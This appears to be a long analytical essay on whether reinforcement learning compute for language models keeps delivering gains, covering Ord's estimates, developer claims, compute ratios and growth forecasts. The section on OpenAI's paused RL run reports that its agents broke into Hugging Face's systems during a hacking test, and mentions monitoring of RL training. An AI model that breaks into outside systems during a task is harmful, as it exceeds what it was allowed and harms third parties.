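| Inference worth 100 times more pretraining | RL slope | RL increase for one GPT generation | Years to reach it |
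|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times (Ord) | Ord's | 1,000,000 times | 10 |
| 225 times (Jones) | Ord's | 50,000 times | 8 |
| 1,000 times | Steeper RL | 1,000 times | 5 |
| 225 times | Steeper RL | 225 times | 4 |

The LessWrong commenter's guess of 1.5 to 2 implies a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which would take five to seven years. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take a little over three years at the same rate, if developers could find enough good text. RL is slower in every row of the table, which supports Ord's general claim. But his conclusion that RL can't feasibly deliver even one more GPT-sized gain depends on numbers near the top of the table, for which the evidence is poor.

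### What the exchange rate leaves out

Comparing RL with inference also assumes that one can replace the other. A second LessWrong commenter doubted this. Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times more RL than the earliest version of the same model, so by Ord's rule that version should match it by thinking 100 times longer. The commenter thought the reason to do RL is that it raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. Epoch AI likewise says that RL lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of inference.

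Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking useful, and believes most of its benefit comes this way. But he argued that developers then pay twice, once to train the model and again every time someone uses it. Many people pay about $1 a day for AI, and he doubted that most would pay more than about $10 a day in the near future. If a GPT-sized gain takes 1,000 times more inference, higher prices can't cover the cost. The commenter replied that a model able to finish longer tasks is worth much more, so customers will pay much more. Ord thought that might be true for some industrial uses such as coding, but was sceptical even there. The price of a fixed level of ability also falls quickly, which supports the commenter's argument.

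Ord later softened his wording. His October essay ends by suggesting that "we may have lost the ability" to turn more compute into more intelligence. He told the commenter that this sounded stronger than he intended, and the November version calls it an ability "we may be losing". He wrote that he does expect AI progress to slow, but that his main claim is only that adding compute will boost progress less than before. In the February thread, he guessed that the boost would be about half as strong, unless developers find something new to scale.

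*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's response on LessWrong, points out that developers have already found something new twice, first RL and then inference. It also estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year and better hardware by 1.4, which together give a tenfold increase every 1.6 years even if spending stays flat as a share of the economy. If the gains in algorithms apply to RL, this growth alone would add about 15 points every 1.6 years on Ord's AIME slope. That would still be a large slowdown from OpenAI's tenfold increase between o1 and o3, which took four months.

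Ord and the second commenter agreed that RL compute will become harder to scale, but disagreed about how much the next increases will help. The commenter expected another thousandfold increase to help at least as much as the last one, because it would make even longer thinking useful.

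## The developers' case that RL is still early on its curve

Ord took his slopes from charts of o1 and o3. Companies that have trained newer models have results he hasn't seen, and they describe the returns to RL much more favourably than he does.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known version of the developers' case in January 2025. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, he wrote that "we are still very early on the scaling curve" because every company was spending little on RL, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". Josh You cautioned that the two figures may not describe any real model, and that Amodei was presumably guessing about other companies from Anthropic's own data.

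Amodei's argument is mainly about price. Raising RL spending from $1 million to $1 billion, the scale he said companies were working towards, takes three tenfold increases, and the largest companies can afford all of them. But the argument holds only for a limited time. Amodei called the moment a "crossover point", at which a new method improves quickly because it is early on its curve. If spending had grown tenfold every four months, the pace of the jump from o1 to o3, it would have risen from $1 million in January 2025 to $1 billion by January 2026. Amodei's essay and Josh You's forecast both imply that such fast gains are temporary.

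### From cheap gains to steady gains

By February 2026 Amodei was making a different claim, that developers were seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that other companies had published mathematics contest scores that rose log-linearly with the length of RL training, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern on "a wide variety of RL tasks". The "end of the exponential" in the title refers to the point at which AI matches the best human experts, which he thinks is only a few years away, rather than to a stall in progress.

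Amodei has held this view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever techniques matter little and that progress depends on about seven things: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two factors related to numerical stability. He counts both predicting text and reaching a goal, as in RL, as objectives that can keep scaling, so he sees no special reason for RL to stall. Under the hypothesis, more compute helps only if developers also have enough varied tasks, and Amodei expects broader training to make the skills generalise.

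Amodei's 2026 claim is about the shape of the curve, whereas his 2025 claim was about how cheap it was to move along it. On a log-linear curve, raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million gains as many points as raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion. But the first step costs an extra $0.9 million and the second an extra $9 billion, about as much as Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Amodei put at $9 billion to $10 billion.

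Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold in each of the previous two years. If that continued and the company spent a constant share of revenue on RL, its RL spending could also grow tenfold a year. The jump from o1 to o3 implied growth of three orders of magnitude a year, so at one order of magnitude a year, a log-linear curve would deliver a third as many points. Amodei told Patel that revenue couldn't keep growing this fast forever, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. So even if he is right about RL, gains from scaling it should slow once the company's revenue limits its spending.

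His claim also doesn't contradict Ord's, because Ord's RL line is log-linear too, but with a shallow slope. To show that Ord is wrong about newer models, a developer would have to publish the slope of its own curve and how much the same money would achieve if spent on pretraining.

### What a scaling law for RL would need

Patel raised this problem in the interview. He said that a few years earlier, public trends showed how pretraining improved over many orders of magnitude of compute, but for RL "there's no publicly known scaling law". He added that it wasn't even clear whether RL was supposed to teach models particular skills or a more general ability to learn. Amodei described what Anthropic sees in reply, but gave no numbers.

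Patel's remark needs a small correction, because in October 2025 *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* had already fitted S-shaped curves to RL runs. Those runs were much smaller than those at leading companies, so they can't confirm what Amodei says about Anthropic's runs.

Microsoft AI, in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), its report on its first in-house reasoning model, shows what a scaling law for pretraining involves. The company fits its results with the formula

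loss = A × C^(−α) + E

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. C is training compute, α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and E is the lower limit the loss approaches. Pretraining therefore has a limit too, so the S-curve's ceiling doesn't by itself make RL worse. The comparison depends on how far away each limit is and how quickly each curve approaches it.

Microsoft AI fits the formula by training a "ladder" of models that share a design but differ in size. Within an experiment, every model is trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter. The design family ranges from 365 million to about 35 billion active parameters, so at a fixed token ratio the largest model takes nearly 10,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest. The company tests at several sizes because improvements seen in small models often shrink as compute grows.

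An equivalent test of RL would repeat the training at several levels of compute with the same base model, tasks and algorithm. Outsiders could then fit a curve to the small runs and check whether it predicts the large one. A rising curve from one run is weaker evidence, because many things can change during the run.

### Microsoft AI's long climb

Microsoft AI's report, published in June 2026, also contains some of the fullest public evidence for the developers' view. The model it describes began RL without any prior training on worked reasoning, and Microsoft did not train it on the output of other developers' models. This avoids the problem with Microsoft's earlier Phi-4-reasoning, which had learned from a stronger model.

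Microsoft AI trained three specialist models separately, one for mathematics, science and competitive programming, one for writing software and using tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It plots the first model's accuracy during RL on the 2025 AIME and on a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and the second model's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified. It describes the gains as log-linear and sustained over "many thousands of steps". Each step used a batch of up to 12,000 attempts, compared with DeepSeek's 512.

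Microsoft AI then combined the three specialists by training one model on their attempts, and finished with a short round of RL. The released model's scores are therefore not the end points of the curves. Its LiveCodeBench score covers the full set of problems. The comparison scores below are the highest among the rival models Microsoft AI lists.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|
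| AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.7% | 93.5% (DeepSeek V4) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.5% | 80.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2% | 92.8% (GPT-5.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.0% | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) |

Excerpts from the model's reasoning give some idea of what improved. One AIME problem asks for the sum of three values of a constant. A weaker version guessed candidates from numbers in the question and answered 704. A stronger version derived four candidates, checked each against the conditions, rejected one and reached the correct answer, 240. On software tasks, stronger versions ran unit tests on their work, while weaker ones made only basic checks.

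This is good evidence that a developer can keep improving a model through a very long period of RL, but much weaker evidence about the return on compute. The mathematics and science curve covers the whole project, including several restarts. When a run collapsed, or when a better base model became available, Microsoft AI took about a million successful attempts from earlier training, trained a base model on them, and resumed RL from there. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from better pretraining. The company also raised the limit on the length of attempts during training, so a late step could use far more compute than an early one.

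The collapses do support the developers on one point, that an engineering fault can stop an RL run from improving long before it reaches any limit of the method. Microsoft AI traced some of the collapses to tiny numerical differences between the software that generated attempts and the software that learned from them. The differences built up until training diverged, and collapses became rarer as the company improved its systems. Anyone who treats a plateau in a small public run as a ceiling may therefore be underestimating RL.

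MAI-Thinking-1's standing against other models weakens this case. It trails the best model in every row of the table, so its curves mostly cover performance levels that other companies' models had already reached. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, its base model took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a sixty-fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. A straight line at that scale doesn't show that the trend stays straight for the largest models. The AIME also can't measure much further improvement, because only 3% of the answers are left to correct.

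The hardware figures suggest that RL at Microsoft AI is no longer small. Its largest RL job used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 generated attempts and 768 updated the model. Pretraining used 8,192 chips of a slightly older type. It lost 51 hours, or 10% of the total, to overhead, which implies that it took about 510 hours and 4.2 million chip-hours. If the two chip types are treated as equal, an RL job as large as the largest one would use that many chip-hours in about five weeks.

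Suppose an RL run did last five weeks, with every step taking the same time. On a log-linear curve, repeating the gain from the last nine-tenths of that run would take ten times as many steps, or nearly a year on the same chips. Doing it in five weeks would take almost 50,000 chips. Some companies have that many, but a run that size is no longer the cheap scaling that Amodei described in January 2025.

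### OpenAI's largest planned run

OpenAI's 2026 statements contain less data on RL than Microsoft AI's report, but they give some indication of its plans. In September it released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

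The results in that post are uneven. Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the score rose from 83.0% to 97.6%. On LifeSciBench, a biology test, it rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%. OpenAI changed both its pretraining and its RL, so these scores don't isolate RL's contribution.

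OpenAI's decisions about future runs are more informative. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. OpenAI gave two main reasons. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. It also had early evidence that Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. In the meantime, OpenAI carried out smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

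The hold ended ten days later. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had restarted the run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, and that the larger RL runs it had delayed were for future versions of Astra. It did not cite poor RL results as a reason for the delay.

OpenAI would be unlikely to plan its largest run yet, hold it back for safety work that it says came at "great cost", and then restart it if it thought RL had stopped producing gains. These decisions are better evidence of OpenAI's expectations than its statements at product launches, because the run uses chips that it could have used for pretraining or sold to customers.

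The run is still only evidence that OpenAI expects it to be worth its price. OpenAI didn't give the run's size in either post. "Largest" could mean twice the size of the previous run or ten times its size, and total compute is growing about fourfold a year anyway. Josh You and Ord both expect RL runs to keep getting bigger, so a bigger run doesn't contradict either of them. A tenfold increase within four months of the last one would be evidence that fast scaling had continued.

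The new safeguards also somewhat increase the compute RL needs. OpenAI now monitors all RL training in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If generating attempts takes 84% of a run's compute, the same as the share of chips Microsoft AI assigned to that task, monitoring adds about 17% to the run's total. At fourfold annual growth, compute increases by that much in six weeks. Delays matter more while developers are still trying to scale quickly. If RL compute would otherwise grow tenfold every four months, a one-month pause leaves it lower by a factor of about 1.8.

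### How much weight insiders deserve

Developers have reasons to be optimistic in public, since they are selling their models and raising money for larger ones. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and closed the launch briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". Companies also choose which curves to publish. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft AI have all published rising RL curves, but a company whose run levelled off would have little commercial reason to publish the result.

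However, OpenAI also described rapid progress when explaining why it had slowed down. In its August post, it said that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made work on safeguards more urgent, and that the capabilities of frontier models were "rapidly accelerating". The claim is more credible here than in a launch post because the delay was costly, although talk of dangerous capabilities can also be good advertising.

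Amodei's forecasting record is hard to judge. In the February interview, he recalled predicting eight or nine months earlier that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He said this had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers, but he also called it "a very weak criterion", since engineers do much more than type code. Patel replied that he saw no surge of new software in the wider world. Amodei may have been right about what the models could do, at least at Anthropic, but not about how much difference it would make elsewhere.

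Insiders see results early, which is why Josh You gave weight to OpenAI's confidence in 2025. Their confidence is good evidence about the next model or two, but much less useful for testing Ord's forecast of appreciable slowing from 2027, which depends on RL runs ten or a hundred times larger than those he had in mind in early 2026. The developers are also extrapolating when they predict the results of runs that no company has yet tried, though they have better data.

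## Whether RL compute has caught up, and how fast it can grow afterwards

Josh You expected RL compute to match pretraining compute by 2026. That forecast is hard to check because most leading developers keep RL's share of training compute secret. The public evidence comes mainly from smaller companies and one chart.

Two companies have claimed that RL used at least as much compute as pretraining. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with a chart of pretraining and RL compute, which Ord reads as about equal. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, made the second claim in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). It scaled RL 20 times further for Composer 1.5, a coding model, than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. Cursor reported that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model had.

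Other developers have disclosed much lower shares. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2, a late-2025 model, was a little over 10% of the pretraining cost. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, lists 763 chip-hours for RL and about 35,000 for continued pretraining, which is further pretraining of an existing model.

| Date | Model | What the developer disclosed | RL compared with pretraining | Reliability |
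|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Chip-hours and, later, the settings of each step | About 20% of FLOP in Epoch AI's estimate; R1-Zero's later-disclosed settings imply 1% or less, and 4% of chip-hours | Good for the later figures |
| By May 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 chip-hours of RL | Under 1% of FLOP | Good, but the model had learned from R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | A chart | About equal | Weak: no units or documentation |
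| Late 2025 | Olmo 3 | Chip-hours by stage | 9% of chip-hours, for all post-training | Good |
| Late 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | One sentence | Over 10% of cost, for all post-training | Fair |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | One sentence | Over 100%, for all post-training | Fair: first-hand, but no figures |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | Chips used in pretraining and in the largest RL job | Unknown | Good for the chips, silent on the ratio |
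| October 2026 | The Indian-language model | Chip-hours by stage | 2% of chip-hours, against continued pretraining only | Good |

The shares show no clear trend over time, because the developers differ in size, in method and in what they count.

### The two claims of parity

xAI's statements about Grok 4 are hard to reconcile. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the company used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Suppose pretraining was the same size for both models, and Grok 4's RL equalled it. Then Grok 3's RL was a tenth of its pretraining, and total training compute rose from 1.1 units to 2, or by a factor of 1.8. But according to R&D World, Elon Musk told viewers of the launch that xAI had increased training by an order of magnitude from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

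If both RL and total compute grew tenfold, pretraining compute did too. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, Grok 4's pretraining would then have used nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from late 2025, says it is dubious that xAI had completed even a 10²⁷ FLOP run. Musk was probably talking about RL alone, which would make the tenfold increase consistent with the chart.

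Nobody outside xAI can confirm this. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* notes that when Grok 4 came out, xAI had published neither a model card nor a description of how it built the model. It is also unclear whether the chart shows FLOP, chip-hours or cost. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* paraphrases xAI as saying that it used its cluster of 200,000 chips to refine Grok's reasoning "at pretraining scale". That sounds more like a description of chips in use than of operations performed.

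Cursor's claim is easier to interpret, but it covers all of post-training. RL probably made up most of that, since RL is the part Cursor scaled up 20 times. If so, Composer 1's RL compute was already more than a twentieth of its pretraining compute, and Cursor's RL compute passed pretraining compute within a few months. That growth was about as fast as the jump from o1 to o3, and came more than a year later. But Cursor gave no absolute figures, and a twentyfold increase is much easier for a small run than for one that already fills a data centre.

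### Why the ratios mislead

The choice of unit alone can move a ratio by a factor of several. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out the usual way of counting FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens:

- pretraining: 6NT
- RL: 2NT to generate the attempts + 6NT to learn from them = 8NT

RL takes another 2NT FLOP if the developer also runs a reference model, an earlier copy used to keep the trained model from drifting too far. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* therefore counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token for RL, or 10 with a reference model. Generation makes up a quarter of the 8 FLOP but takes a much larger share of the chips' time.

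Chip-hours convert to FLOP as follows:

RL's FLOP ratio = RL's chip-hour ratio × (RL utilisation ÷ pretraining utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume ranges with midpoints of 12.5% for RL and 25% for pretraining. At those midpoints, a model with equal chip-hours for both stages would use half as many FLOP for RL as for pretraining. At the extremes of the ranges, RL would use between 14% and 133% as many FLOP as pretraining. If xAI's chart shows chip-hours, Grok 4's RL may have used far fewer FLOP than its pretraining. The figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra also depends on utilisation, because Epoch AI converted Nvidia's chip-hours into FLOP by assuming 30%. At 10%, the RL compute would be a third as large.

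Estimates that multiply the number of steps by the number of attempts per step also miss the compute used for attempts that the developer generates but leaves out of training batches. Microsoft AI first has its model try each problem 16 times, and drops the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the attempts succeed. It then generates a full group of 128 attempts for each remaining problem, and drops the problem if the success rate is below 10% or above 80%.

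Cursor and DeepSeek also both reported figures for post-training as a whole, which can include much more than RL. For the Indian-language model, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, took about 17,200 chip-hours, more than 20 times as many as RL. Post-training as a whole took 51% as many chip-hours as continued pretraining, while RL alone took 2%.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another, makes the boundary even harder to draw. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trains specialist models by RL and then combines them by on-policy distillation. The combined model writes its own attempts, as in RL, but learns by matching the specialists' probabilities for each token rather than from a score. This step replaced an RL stage in the pipeline for V3.2. A strict count of RL compute would leave it out, although it requires generating text just as RL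 does. It also isn't obvious whether the specialists' RL should count toward the final model's total.

Cursor has mixed the two methods in one run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool it doesn't have. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and the model with the hint becomes the teacher for the model without it. The rest of the attempt still gets an ordinary RL score.

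Compute estimates usually leave out the compute used to prepare RL tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek changed little in its training algorithms for a model it released in September 2026, and put most of its effort into automated pipelines that create and check tasks. If models write and test those tasks, they use compute that belongs to neither pretraining nor RL training.

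RL compute can easily catch up with a developer's own pretraining compute when the base model is small or comes from another company. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and did some continued pretraining before RL. Cursor's RL compute could be many times its own pretraining compute and still be small compared with Moonshot's.

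Large companies can also raise the ratio of RL to pretraining compute by using less pretraining compute. Transformer reports that Epoch AI estimates GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, says OpenAI used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so RL compute grew for 18 months while pretraining compute stayed fixed. Nesov thinks o3 had a newer base model, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed either account.

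More efficient pretraining also helps RL compute catch up. If RL uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and the developer finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, RL catches up without growing. The start-up Magic claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, but no outside group appears to have verified this.

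The ratio of RL to pretraining compute can also fall. If a developer uses equal amounts of both, then switches to a base model with ten times the pretraining compute and keeps RL compute the same, the ratio drops to 10%. RL compute may therefore have to catch up more than once, and a high ratio for one model is weak evidence that the next model's ratio will be high.

All the ratios in the table also leave out research. The Indian-language ledger, for example, excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches.

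### Who has probably caught up

xAI probably reached parity with Grok 4 in chip-hours. In FLOP, RL was more likely about half the size of pretraining, if Denain and Wu's utilisation figures apply. This rests on a company's launch chart, so even the first statement deserves only moderate confidence.

Cursor's post-training almost certainly used more compute than the pretraining of its base model, and its RL alone probably did too. But Cursor's run was far smaller than the largest that anyone could afford. In May 2026 it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times more total compute. Cursor's RL compute may therefore grow a great deal even after catching up with pretraining.

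The evidence for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is only indirect. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis described RL spending at the labs as generally small, especially next to pretraining. A month later, in launch remarks quoted by R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed that Grok 4 had used ten times more RL compute than any rival model. He can't have known his rivals' figures, but his claim agrees with the SemiAnalysis account. By October, Ord thought RL compute at the three companies was probably close to parity with pretraining, and Transformer reported around the same time that the costs of post-training and pretraining were becoming comparable.

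Growth rates give a rough estimate of when RL compute would catch up with pretraining compute. Suppose a rival's RL compute was a tenth of its pretraining compute in July 2025. If RL compute then grew as fast as it did between o1 and o3, and pretraining compute stayed constant, the two would have matched by November 2025. If RL compute instead grew tenfold a year while pretraining compute grew fourfold, they would not match until early 2028. The first scenario's RL growth is too fast for companies that already had large RL runs, and the second scenario does not account for the evidence that OpenAI held back its pretraining compute.

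OpenAI's RL compute has more likely than not passed the compute used to pretrain a base model as old as GPT-4o. It is unclear whether it matches the pretraining compute of GPT-6 Astra, which came from OpenAI's largest training run. At Anthropic and Google, RL compute is probably within a factor of a few of pretraining compute, but nobody has published a measurement that would confirm this.

DeepSeek's RL compute had probably not caught up with its pretraining compute in V3.2, since the whole post-training budget was only a little over a tenth of pretraining. Its reports on V4 and V4.1 Flash describe the training methods but don't give RL's share of compute. Microsoft AI might have come close in chip-hours, because an RL job at its largest size would match pretraining in five weeks, but it didn't disclose how long its jobs ran.

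Uncertainty about the current size of RL compute matters less than it might seem for how long RL can keep scaling quickly. If RL uses a third as much compute as pretraining, it makes up a quarter of total training compute, and another tenfold increase in RL would multiply the total by 3.25. If total compute grows fourfold a year, that would take about ten months, compared with 15 months if RL already equals pretraining and the four months between o1 and o3.

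### The last gain from shifting compute

A developer that splits its compute equally between pretraining and RL can still move more of it to RL. If total compute stays the same and RL's share rises from 50% to 90%, RL compute grows by a factor of 1.8, a one-time gain equal to about five months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. Moving all compute to RL would only double RL compute.

Moving compute from pretraining to RL also produces a weaker base model, since pretraining falls from 50% of the total to 10%. A company can avoid this by keeping a base it has already trained and using all its new training compute for RL, as SemiAnalysis believes OpenAI did. But if the company previously split its compute equally, this can at most double RL compute for a given total, and the base becomes outdated as rivals train better ones.

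Better use of the chips could add somewhat more. If a developer raised RL utilisation from 5% to 20%, the two ends of Denain and Wu's range, the same chips would perform four times as many useful operations. Lower numerical precision roughly doubles the arithmetic rate, but it may be harder to use in RL than in pretraining. Microsoft AI kept 16-bit numbers for both generating and learning because the lower-precision options it tested made RL less stable, although Nvidia did generate attempts for Llama-Nemotron Ultra in 8-bit precision.

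### How fast the total can grow

Once these gains are used up, RL compute grows at the same rate as total training compute. A tenfold increase takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(annual growth factor) years. Forecasters mostly agree about the next two years but disagree about the years after that.

| Basis | Annual growth | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute from o1 to o3 | 1,000 times | 4 months |
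| Total compute, Epoch AI's faster rate | 5 times | 1.4 years |
| Total compute, Epoch AI's slower rate | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| Nesov, until about 2028 | 3.55 times | 1.8 years |
| A commenter on Nesov's post, for the next few years | 3.4 times | 1.9 years |
| The same commenter, later | 1.56 times | 5.2 years |
| Nesov, once funding stops growing | 1.4 times | 6.8 years |

Josh You considers the top of Epoch AI's range ambitious. He told Transformer that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic. A release every three years might be feasible but would still require fivefold growth each year.

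Nesov's 3.55 comes from the growth of the largest training systems. In *Slowdown After 2028* he starts with the 24,000 chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, which had a combined peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Systems of 100,000 newer chips reached 10²⁰ in 2024, and he projected 1.1 × 10²¹ for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

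Capacity has kept up with this projection. Cursor says that Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data centre it is using, has the equivalent of a million H100 chips. Nesov assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100, which puts the site's peak at 10²¹ FLOP per second, almost exactly what he expected of the largest systems in 2026. A training run may use less than the peak, though, because the data centre's owner may divide the chips among several jobs.

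The largest pretraining runs seem to have fallen behind the trend of fourfold annual growth in training compute. In late 2025, Josh You didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Grok 3 had already used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025, and fourfold annual growth from there would reach more than 6 × 10²⁷ by January 2027. If total training compute has followed the trend and pretraining has only reached 10²⁷, RL must make up more than four-fifths of the largest runs. Otherwise, total compute has grown more slowly than fourfold a year, and RL compute will too once it has caught up. It isn't yet possible to tell from companies' published figures which is true.

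### When funding stops growing

Nesov expects compute growth to slow around 2028 because of cost. He estimates that a leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, an increase of 2.35 times a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Spending $140 billion is conceivable, because Microsoft and Alphabet together planned to spend $165 billion on data centres in 2025, according to Transformer. Nesov thinks spending $770 billion probably can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If budgets stop growing, compute will grow only about 1.4 times a year, as chips get cheaper for a given performance.

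The commenter gets a similar near-term growth rate from chip supply. The commenter estimates that each year chips get 1.35 times better, manufacturers produce 1.65 times more chip area for AI, and the share of those chips used in one training run grows 1.5 times, which together give growth of about 3.4 times a year. The last two factors can't keep growing that fast, because AI can take over only so much of the existing chip factories and one run's share can't exceed 100%. The commenter therefore expects long-run growth of 1.56 times a year, with 1.3 from production and 1.2 from better chips.

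The leading developers as a group can't outgrow the world's supply of AI chips for long. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. If that share was 12.5% and grows 1.5-fold each year, it would reach half in spring 2029. But OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably had somewhat less than half by the end of 2025. If they had 40%, taking every remaining chip would multiply their combined compute by only 2.5. One company could still grow quickly at the others' expense.

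Nesov and the commenter also disagree about profit margins. If spending stalls, chip makers may have to cut prices, which would let developers buy more compute for the same money. Nesov estimates that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of a training system's cost. Removing them would give a one-time increase in compute of about 2.5 times, which is less than three years of growth at his slow rate. Another commenter thinks price-performance could improve unusually fast until 2030, partly because of falling margins, which would make the slowdown less sharp but not prevent it.

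When compute growth slows matters far more than which of the faster rates it follows before then. If total compute grows fourfold a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030, it increases about 360 times. If it grows 3.55 times a year until the end of 2028 and 1.4 times a year after that, it increases about 34 times. If a developer's RL compute has already caught up, it would grow by roughly the same factors, or 2.6 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, in just over four years. At the pace of the jump from o1 to o3, those increases would take about ten months and six months, respectively.

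## How much of the gain comes from RL and how much from longer answers

Some of the gain usually credited to RL comes from the longer answers that reasoning models write. RL and longer answers have different costs and different limits, so it matters how much of the gain comes from each.

Developers pay for RL training once, but they pay for longer answers every time the model is used. Suppose extra RL costs $100 million and the model then writes 10 billion answers. The training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. If the training also makes answers 30 times longer, an answer that used to cost one cent to generate now costs 30 cents, however many customers the developer has.

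Training budgets limit RL compute, while answer length depends on what customers will pay and how long they will wait. At some point, more thinking also stops helping.

### Comparing models at equal length

One way to separate the effect of RL from that of longer answers is to compare a reasoning model with its base model at equal output length, and then let the reasoning model write more. Ord's October 2025 essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* does this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with different amounts of thinking. Anthropic hasn't said what the base model for 3.7 Sonnet was, so Ord assumed it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

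He plotted scores against output tokens on a logarithmic axis and drew a line through the results for 3.7 Sonnet. The older model's score falls slightly below the line. That vertical gap is the gain from RL at the same answer length, and the rise along the line from there is the gain from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
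|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer answers had chains of thought up to 30 times as long. At fixed length, RL accounts for 8% to 37% of the gain.

Fitting a straight line affects the Mock AIME result most, because scores there come close to one end of the scale. But when Ord used S-shaped curves instead, he still found that RL contributed much less of the gain than longer answers did. If Anthropic had also improved the base model before adding RL, RL's share would be even smaller. The bigger limitation is that the evidence comes from one early reasoning model from one company.

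Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already studied the same pair of models and found a more even split. They estimated how many times as much pretraining compute a non-reasoning model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart's score. Within a family of models, they fitted an S-curve relating pretraining compute to scores, read off the compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the non-reasoning model's compute. They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The estimates for the Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

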